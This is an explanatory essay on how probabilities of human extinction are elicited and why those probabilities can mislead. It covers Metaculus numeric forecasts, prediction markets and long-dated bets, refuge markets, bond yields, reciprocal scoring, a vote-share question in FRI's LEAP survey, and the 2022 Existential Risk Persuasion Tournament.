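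According to Metaculus' developer documentation, a numeric forecast normally consists of the probabilities that the answer will be at or below each of 201 points, spaced from the bottom of the permitted range to the top. If the lower bound is "open", forecasters can also put some probability below it.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score depends on the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer. A tall, narrow curve scores well if it covers the true answer and badly otherwise. When the answer falls below the range, Metaculus instead scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster put below the range.

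### A population forecast for 2122

The tournament's population question covers five years: 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The first has resolved, at 8.09 billion. Public forecasters gave these figures for the rest in Metaculus' *What will the world population be in the following years?*:

| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.17 billion | 8.22 billion | 8.27 billion |
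| 2032 | 8.28 billion | 8.59 billion | 8.85 billion |
| 2052 | 8.63 billion | 9.54 billion | 10.4 billion |
| 2122 | 7.02 billion | 9.2 billion | 11.5 billion |

Metaculus also put the question to about 20 "Pro Forecasters", chosen from the top 2% of its users. At least ten of these forecasters answered each question. Most expected a population of around 8 or 9 billion in 2122, but they gave a 16% chance that it would be below 500 million.

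That is far more than the 3.3% chance of a 95% fall implied by the all-cause questions, even though a drop from a peak of 10 billion to 500 million is also a 95% fall. The later date explains only a little of the difference, because if the risk is the same every year, 3.3% by 2100 becomes about 4.3% by 2122.

The tournament's definition of a human may also be part of the explanation. Like the rule for the extinction question, it excludes people who have become software, and it also excludes anyone whose genes have changed too much to have children with people of 2022. In their answers to a question about marriage, some of the Pros mentioned futures in which most people live as software.

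The 16% is therefore not a probability of extinction in the ordinary sense. If all of it came from disasters and the survivors had a 22% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be 3.5%, nearly five times the figure from the chain. If half of the 16% came from people becoming software, the probability would be 1.8%. The forecast does not show how the Pros divided the 16%.

### Why the tail is unreliable

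The Pros' forecast also does not distinguish between 400 million survivors and none, because all outcomes below 500 million count the same. The tournament invited forecasters who expected extinction to put their probability in that range. Lowering the bound to 5,000 people would separate the two outcomes, but most of the scale might then cover populations that few forecasters had thought about.

Any estimate of the missing detail from the quartiles depends almost entirely on the curve one assumes. A normal distribution that matches the spread of the public forecast for 2122 gives a 0.4% chance of a population below 500 million. A lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero, fits the quartiles about as well but gives a chance of less than one in a trillion. The normal curve also gives inconsistent results across questions. In Metaculus' *What will be the world population in the following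 years?* (2022), the quartiles for about 2100 are 6.14 and 12.6 billion, with a median of 9.24 billion. The same calculation there gives 3.4%, about eight times the figure for 2122, even though the date is two decades earlier.

The software can add probability that the forecaster did not intend. Each of the 201 values must be at least 0.005 percentage points above the one before, and at least 0.1% of the probability must lie below an open lower bound. The question about 2023 had a range of 7 to 8.5 billion, and the public forecast put exactly 0.1% below 7 billion. People may have believed that was the chance of losing a billion people so soon, but they could not have entered a lower number.

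On a wider range, the minimum probability in each step could be enough to create an apparent risk of extinction. On a logarithmic scale from 500,000 to 50 billion people, for example, three-fifths of the steps would lie below 500 million, and together they would hold at least 0.6% of the probability. An analyst could mistake this for a forecast of catastrophe with more than half the 1% probability on the direct extinction question.

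Forecasters have little reason to correct the tail. If the population turns out to be in the normal range, moving 1% of the probability from the tail to the rest of the curve raises the score by only about 0.01. Doubling the height of the curve at the right answer raises it by 0.69. The tournament's prizes did not help, because they rewarded accuracy only on the questions for 2023 and 2025. Metaculus offered $8,000 for each of those two years, and $4,000 for good comments on the questions for 2032, 2052 and 2122.

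The near-term questions require a different skill. The Pros thought the main uncertainty in the 2023 population was how statisticians would revise their estimates for countries with poor data. The result of 8.09 billion was just above the public forecast's upper quartile of 8.08 billion, but that miss doesn't measure how well anyone judged the risk of nuclear war.

For later dates, forecasters also began with birth rates. The Pros expected slightly fewer people in 2052 than the UN's 9.79 billion, because they thought faster economic growth and better access to contraception would reduce family sizes. The 215 people who answered *What will be the world population on December 31, 2050?* (jzima, 2017) forecast 9.56 billion, close to the UN projection of 9.7 billion quoted in the question's introductory text, Metaculus' *World Population in 2050* (2017).

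This is a sensible way to find the middle of the distribution. The Pros then allowed for nuclear war, AI and engineered diseases, and on some questions they described adding a small separate component for disasters to the curve. The size of that component is a direct guess at the probability of catastrophe, and the demographic projections provide no evidence for it.

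## Bets and prediction markets on the end of humanity

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an event, and a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens. If a "yes" share in a candidate's victory costs 60 cents, anyone who puts the chance at 70% can expect to profit by buying. Such trades move the price towards the traders' combined estimate, so observers read it as a probability.

### Why the price of an extinction share is not a probability

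A "yes" share in human extinction wins only if no one is left to collect the money. It is therefore worth nothing to keep, whether the holder puts the risk at 1% or 90%. A trader might still buy one in the hope of selling it after a scare, but the next owner would have the same problem.

The matching "no" share pays $1 if humanity survives, but the "yes" price can stay well above zero even when traders are certain of survival, because they could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose the two prices add up to $1 and other investments earn 3% a year after inflation. A dollar due in four years is then worth 89 cents today, so a trader who is certain of survival has no reason to pay more than that for a "no" share, and therefore no reason to bet against a "yes" price below 11 cents. If the market closes in 74 years, the dollar is worth 11 cents today, and the same trader has no reason to bet against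 a "yes" price below 89 cents.

The rules for resolution affect the price too. In 2024, Manifold had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. One stood at 7%. The other, at 12%, was due to resolve as "N/A" in 2027, which would cancel its trades. Someone who thought 12% was far too high could not profit by holding a "no" share to the end, which may explain the gap.

### Paying the pessimist first

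A bet on extinction can still work if the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Under these terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone in control of an AI destroys the world on purpose, although nobody would be left to pay. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's heir must pay if the inheritance is worth more than $200. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause,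 because he could not collect if the world ended.

### What the bet implies about the odds

If p is the chance of doom and r is the yearly return, after inflation, that the lender wants for waiting 13 years, the lender breaks even when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)¹³

At 3% a year, $100 grows to $147, and p comes to 1 − 147/200, or about 27%. Caplan should then accept if he thinks doom is less likely than that, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it is more likely. The result depends heavily on the return:

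| Yearly return after inflation | $100 after 13 years | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

The formula also assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $100. If he would have saved it at 3% instead, he would have $147 if humanity survived, compared with $200 from the bet. Doom would leave him with nothing either way, so the bet would be the better choice at any probability of doom. Caplan therefore calls it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". Likewise, if a bank would have lent Yudkowsky the money until 2030 at less than 5.5% above inflation, borrowing from the bank would have been cheaper than the bet, whatever he believed about AI.

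Caplan's break-even point also depends on how likely he thought Yudkowsky was to pay. At a 3% return, a 10% chance of default would lower it from 27% to 18%, and a 27% chance would lower it to zero.

Yudkowsky's break-even point depends on how much he values money at each date. If he expects to be rich if AI goes well, so that a dollar in 2030 will matter a quarter less to him on top of the 3% a year, he should take the bet if he puts doom above 2%. If he has little use for extra money today and values it at half its later worth, he should take the bet only if he puts doom above 63%. An outsider who doesn't know how each man values money at each date cannot work out either man's probability of doom from the fact that they agreed to bet.

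*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, on harsher terms for the pessimist. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. That is a return of at least 19% a year, and at an interest rate of 3% the break-even chance of doom rises to about 44%. These terms are better evidence that the borrower is a pessimist, but the sum is small enough that Colburn might have accepted partly to make a point in public.

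Caplan adds that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be. But not borrowing is no sign that someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% is insincere. For someone who values spending equally now and in four years, a four-year loan at 10% above inflation is worth taking only if the chance of doom in that time is above 32%. Heavy borrowing is even less attractive because each extra dollar spent now brings less enjoyment than the one before, and a large debt would be ruinous if the world went on.

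### Markets that resolve on a poll or survey

Traders can also bet on something that people will be able to observe, such as what experts say about the risk. For Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*, the market's creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and "superintelligences" in 2100. The creator will ask them what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The price is 38%, from 17 traders.

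Every trader who is right can collect, but the poll of experts in 2100 will take place only if humanity survives, and survival is evidence that the risk was low. Suppose a trader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 60% or 2%, and that the experts will know which it was. The trader's own estimate of the risk is then 31%. But humanity is much more likely to reach 2100 if the risk was 2%, so the trader should expect a poll result of about 19%. A commenter on the market also expected enormous hindsight bias, but another replied that people have judged the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without it.

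A question about a survey of experts can be resolved much sooner. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median answer in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a survey of AI researchers, will be above 5%. It has 49 traders and a price of 69%. That price is the chance that the survey median will rise, since the median was exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023. A new median of 6% would be enough for a "yes".

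Traders also had to guess which survey would count. One run in 2023 and published in January 2024 might have resolved the market as "no" if "next" was read literally. The market's creator later said the 2024 survey would decide it, and extended the deadline to wait for the results. The choice of question matters just as much, because another question in the same surveys, about humans losing control of AI, had a median answer of 10%.

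### How few traders can stand behind a price

Manifold shows prices even when almost nobody has traded. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, traders bet on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 under each of eight conditions from FRI's study with AI experts. Prices range from 4%, if the world responds adequately to an AI catastrophe before 2050, to 66%, if it does not. Two people had traded a total of 230 units of play money.

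The prices are also very hard to reconcile with one another. Six of the eight conditions form pairs of opposites, and the overall probability must lie between the two prices in each pair:

| Condition | Price if it happens | Price if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| An AI system is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
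| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

The three rows are consistent only if the overall probability is about 13% and it is practically certain that nobody will shut down an AI system for seeking power and that revenue will keep doubling. In a busy market, traders could profit by correcting such prices, but nobody had done so here. The 13% is more than six times the 2% that 76 Metaculus forecasters gave for the same event.

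### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading something that stays valuable until very near the end. In *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a refuge in a mine with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there, and the doors would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Investors would trade tickets for the amateurs' places on future dates, and ticket prices would rise with the perceived chance of disaster.

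The price would also rise and fall with interest rates and general wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic hotel that offers little protection. The number of hotel tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket measures the danger. Some tickets would be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a geoengineering programme. If a refuge ticket trades for fewer hotel tickets with the policy than without it, traders expect the policy to make disaster less likely.

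To see what the ratio measures, suppose a hotel stay is worth $1,000 and a place in the refuge would be worth $1 million in a disaster. If the chance of disaster on that date is 0.1% and the holder has a 50% chance of getting in, the refuge ticket is worth

$1,000 + 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $1,500

or 1.5 hotel tickets. A 0.2% chance of disaster and a 25% chance of getting in would give the same price. Hanson's answer is that doubts about getting in would distort a comparison between policies only if the policy itself affected them. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it does not turn the ratio into a probability. One commenter on Overcoming Bias expected people in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as war looked likely.

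A worse problem is that refuge ticket prices leave out the disasters that would end humanity. The tickets are valuable because the refuge would survive some disasters, but one that also killed the people inside would add nothing to the price.

The post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a different objection, that the market would punish only overestimates of the risk. People who overestimate it gradually lose money on tickets they never use, while people who underestimate it come out ahead every year until disaster strikes. The post suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or accidents at biotech laboratories. Traders would then learn from frequent results, but someone would still have to estimate, without help from those results, how often a near miss turns into extinction.

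### Long-term interest rates

Anyone who buys a 30-year bond gives up money now for money later, much as Caplan did, so bond yields might show how many investors expect to be around to collect. Other asset prices are less useful for this. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that all assets are worthless after extinction, so the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

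Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon will save less, and that borrowers will then have to offer higher interest. People who expect to be much richer will also save less. In the simplest model, the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + g/σ

where ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 1%, the rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, it would be 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, so a 1% risk each year raises the rate by about one percentage point.

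A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either extinction or great wealth. A low rate is easier to interpret. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year rates were low, and they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

Rates have risen since. Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, in a 31 March interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By 3 December it was 3.31%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. If fear of extinction explained the whole increase since March, investors would have priced in an additional extinction risk of about 15% over 30 years.

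Analysts have more ordinary explanations for the rise in yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. A strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks investors may expect an AI-driven productivity boom. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt, because long-term yields barely changed when AI stocks fell sharply in early November.

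A small risk of extinction would be undetectable among these forces. Metaculus' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would raise the yield by about 0.014 percentage points if the risk were spread evenly over the years. The 30-year real yield rose by twice that on 3 December.

The main theoretical objection is that AI could push interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca that allows for differences between households. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they are unsure how they will fare. Maresca's result concerns growth, and extinction risk on its own would still raise rates in the models that Chow and colleagues reviewed. But AI might bring both faster growth and extinction risk, and the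 growth could lower rates enough to hide the effect of the risk.

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that bond yields fell around them, with average declines of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, lasting about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either the consumption growth investors expected or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an end to scarcity. If it lowered the chance of an extreme outcome, the drop would have to be 0.098 percentage points per release. If those drops were permanent, 30 of them would add up to 2.9 points, so investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That is hard to believe, and Andrews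 and Farboodi list several other explanations, including that good news about AI makes government debt look safer.

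## Paying forecasters to predict one another

An analyst can infer a probability from a bond yield or a ticket price only after accounting for everything else that affects the yield or price. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters state the probability directly and are paid according to how well it predicts the forecasts of other skilled people.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them at random into two teams that have no contact with each other. Both teams receive the same question, such as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Members research the question, debate it within their own team and submit individual forecasts. The organiser then pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

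If Team A's median is 0.8%, a member of Team B who predicted 1% scores better than one who predicted 3%. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as the last forecast arrives. Forecasters therefore expect to be alive when they are paid, which removes the incentive to report zero.

Karger and colleagues square the distance from the other team's median, so incentives at small probabilities remain as weak as under a Brier score. Comparing the logarithms of the forecasts would strengthen these incentives, because the gap between 0.1% and 1% would then count as much as the gap between 1% and 10%.

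### Why honest effort could be the best strategy

The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, so each reader tries to predict the others' choices instead of judging the faces. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting others' answers, but the organiser carefully chooses whose answers they predict. If the other team will work out the most accurate answer it can, the way to predict its answer is to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

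Other answers can be stable too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and all three win a prize if their answers match. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Matching on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize.

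The paper rules out outcomes in which forecasters avoid the work by assuming that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person does, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. The prize must also be worth the effort. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, all three have already lost the prize because of Anna's answer, and neither Bob nor Charlie can win it back by changing only his own answer. By the paper's definition, this is also an equilibrium, although nobody earns anything.

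The difficulty grows when forecasters have to match a median. Suppose each team has 12 members, of whom one does the modelling and 11 say zero. Both medians are zero, so the lazy members get perfect scores and the honest ones get the worst. If the target were the average, one honest member on each team would be enough in theory, because the honest answers would raise the average and the others would have to keep raising theirs to match it until they reached 500 million. Karger and colleagues chose the median so that a few outliers could not distort the target, but this also prevents one honest forecaster from moving it away from zero. The method therefore needs most members of each team to work in good faith.

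Forecasters paid to predict another team's answer about extinction can easily avoid estimating the risk themselves by looking up the 1% on Metaculus and guessing that the other team has looked it up too.

The paper also has a more general model, in which a prize for agreement buys effort. Let θ be the right answer. A forecaster who puts in effort e obtains an estimate of θ that is right on average and has variance 1/e, and then reports f. The payoff is

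−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average forecast of the others and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The forecaster's concern for the truth is α, and π is the strength of the prize. The best report is

f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

If everyone's estimates are unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is the best guess of both θ and f̄, so honesty pays best. With many forecasters the errors in f̄ cancel out, and the expected penalty is (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort costs c, the best choice is

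e = √((α + π) / c)

Raising α + π from 1 to 4 therefore doubles the effort. Without a prize, only α remains, and the organiser has little control over how much people care about the truth.

Real forecasters might not behave as the model assumes. Some might skew their answers because they think the other team is too optimistic, which is one reason to recruit people known for good calibration. Friends on opposite teams might collude, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous or scoring each person against several teams. They would also discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges rate the written explanations.

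Private knowledge is harder to deal with, because someone who has read an important article in an obscure language does best to ignore it if the other team will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, as might be the case for confidential laboratory results, the chance that all 50 miss it is 61%. Anyone who does find it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

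### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues reported two studies in October 2021. For the first, they recruited online participants in early June 2021 and kept 1,284 after exclusions. Each participant answered ten questions about 30 June, giving a median and four other percentiles for each. The subjects included COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes.

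The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, under what the paper calls Brier scoring. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. In the results, errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better:

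| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Forecasters' best guesses were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under Brier scoring, which uses real outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. On the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). The percentile result matters for extinction questions because they concern the far end of a distribution.

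The participants were not especially good at predicting the panel. For new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group answered 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000. The reciprocal group seem to have researched the event, much as the Brier group did, after being told that accuracy was the best way to win. The study is good evidence that people will work for such a prize when they believe accuracy is the best way to win it, but it could not show whether experienced competitors would find a shortcut. It also used a fixed panel as the target, so it did not test two teams predicting each other.

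In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also estimated the deaths under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. No later data could settle these hypothetical questions. For the first four days, members worked alone, without seeing their teammates' forecasts.

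The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Together they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked first among the single policies. However, the versions that governments adopted were often less strict.

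The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. For 2020 the combined median was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000. By 29 September 2021 almost 317,000 people had died, already more than the 300,000 the forecasters had given as their 95th percentile for the whole year. People can agree closely on the effects of policies and still badly misjudge the size of the disaster, though one bad miss in a pandemic does not discredit the method.

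In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by an average of about 15%. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The forecasters were chosen for their track records, so a less select group might depart further from its beliefs.

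### When both teams share a mistake

Suppose both teams put extinction at 0.5%, but the evidence really supports 5%. Everyone who says 0.5% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who has spotted the mistake faces a penalty for correcting it. In the model above, if the prize counts four times as much as the truth for that person, the best report is

(1 × 5% + 4 × 0.5%) / 5 = 1.4%

With a prize twice as large, it falls to 1%. A bigger prize therefore increases both effort and conformity. The two teams' agreement can't be used to detect a shared error, because a shared insight would make them agree just as much.

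In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", below the gold standard of real outcomes, and recommend treating them as imperfect proxies. The scores deserve trust only if they reduce random variation and bias in the forecasts, or help to predict observable events.

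One proposed check pairs every question about a future event with a question about the other team's forecast of it. Researchers could then see how well agreement in one year predicts outcomes in the next, and how quickly that connection weakens as the dates move further away. Karger and colleagues hypothesize that accuracy will decline more slowly under reciprocal scoring, because forecasters know they will soon receive a score.

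The checks are useful, but none of them tests forecasts of extinction itself. A team might predict next year's AI benchmarks or disease outbreaks well and still misjudge how often such developments end in extinction. The XPT, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, has the same limitation.

Choosing teams with different assumptions would make a shared mistake less likely. Karger and colleagues discuss a variant, developed for forecasts about China, in which forecasters try to predict what each of four schools of thought will say. For extinction, an organiser could ask forecasters to predict the median answer of a group that is worried about AI and of a group that is not. That would test how well they understand each side, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each side deserves.

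### Three related methods

Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks respondents to answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents expect 10% of the group to put extinction risk above 5%, but 20% do. Anyone who chose that answer scores ln(20/10), or 0.69, while anyone who chose the opposite answer scores −0.12. Respondents also receive a separate reward for predicting the distribution well.

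The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each expects their own answer to be surprisingly popular. People in the minority can therefore earn more by answering honestly than by joining the majority, which is not possible under reciprocal scoring. But the method rewards honest answers even if the group is wrong.

In a self-resolving market, participants report probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report there is a small chance that the market closes. If that chance is 5%, a market lasts 20 reports on average. When the market closes, the organiser pays most participants according to how close they came to the final report, on the theory that the last person had the most information. Nobody knows who will be last, so nobody can plan to give the report used to score the others. However,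 if everyone comes to accept the same error, the final report will contain it too.

Organisers can also ask people what a later group will forecast. In 2026, for example, someone might predict the probability that forecasters in 2031 will give to extinction by 2100. A consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If new evidence has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 3% and will otherwise lower it to a third of 1%, today's estimate should be 1%. Each group could predict the next group's forecast, so that a chain of five-year questions would reach a distant deadline.

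The chain underestimates extinction risk because the later forecasters exist only if humanity has survived so far. If the risk is 1% by 2100 and spread evenly over the years, forecasters in 2031 will give about 0.93%, since five years of risk will have passed. Each link lowers the estimate only slightly, but the reductions accumulate. The last group, alive at the deadline, will answer zero, and if every earlier group correctly predicts the next, the answer today will be zero as well. To avoid this, the forecasters at each link would have to add the chance of extinction before the next one, and nobody could collect a reward for getting that part right.

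### How a share of votes became a probability

Since June 2025, FRI has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop cures for cancer. FRI asked respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

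In November 2025, FRI reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and in a forum post that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard compared the question to an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning.

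The relation between the two numbers is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability that "rapid" is really the best match, a is the share of panelists who would choose it in that case, and b is the share who would choose it even though another scenario fitted better. In an example from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and that the panel has 57 members. If progress is rapid, 49 of them will choose "rapid", and if it is not, 13 still will. The expected number is

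0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3

which is 37% of the panel. (titotal's rounded figure is 35%.) FRI was going to score the answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer would have been 37%, far above the probability of 23%.

Working backwards, a reader who sees only the 23% cannot recover the probability without knowing what the expert thinks of the panel:

| Panelists choosing "rapid" if it is the best match | Panelists choosing it if it is not | Probability that "rapid" is the best match, if the expected share is 23% |
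|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

Only the first row supports FRI's original wording in general, and it requires a panel that never disagrees and never makes a mistake.

A footnote in the original report described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". titotal took this to mean the chance that "rapid" would be their most common choice. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose it 90% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, should answer 36%. Respondents probably confused these questions, since the people who wrote the report did. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

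By 2 December 2025 FRI had corrected the report and the forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists "will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors had also agreed to clarify that the question was about the best match among three descriptions. Someone who expects progress to fall well short of the rapid scenario, but end up closer to it than to the moderate one, should still count that outcome as "rapid".

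FRI defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast could not be scored, but the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger of FRI added that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, but that this person's prediction of the other experts' votes would still be informative. Karger also pointed out that the report's five main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted much of this but recommended also asking for the probability directly, alongside questions that FRI could score. Asking both kinds of question is the better design, because readers cannot tell from the corrected wording which question each respondent had answered. FRI asked panelists for timelines for a rapid scenario in a later wave, described in its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

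In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict another team's median probability, so if everyone on that team believes 23%, the right prediction is 23%. A vote share, by contrast, mixes the probability of an event with the number of people who will misjudge it, and for rare events the misjudgments can dominate. Suppose a panel will vote in 2030 on whether humanity has permanently lost control of its future. A forecaster gives this a 0.1% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to vote yes if it has happened and 2% to vote yes if it has not. The forecaster should then predict that 2.1% of the panel will vote yes, which is about 21 times the forecaster's probability for the event.

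## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the XPT forecast the dangers from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI, and tried to persuade one another. They gave their own probabilities of extinction and predicted what other people would say, and the organizers kept the two sets of answers separate.

Karger and Tetlock had applied for the funding in the summer of 2021. Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people quoted its table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity because little else existed. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Earlier estimates of the risk from AI had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction, so nobody could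 compare them.

### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these figures, as does FRI's overview page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts reviewed each applicant's publications and work history to decide whether the person was an expert, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers took more AI specialists than climate change specialists because more of the questions were about AI.

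The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

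All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI model, and could choose to answer the rest.

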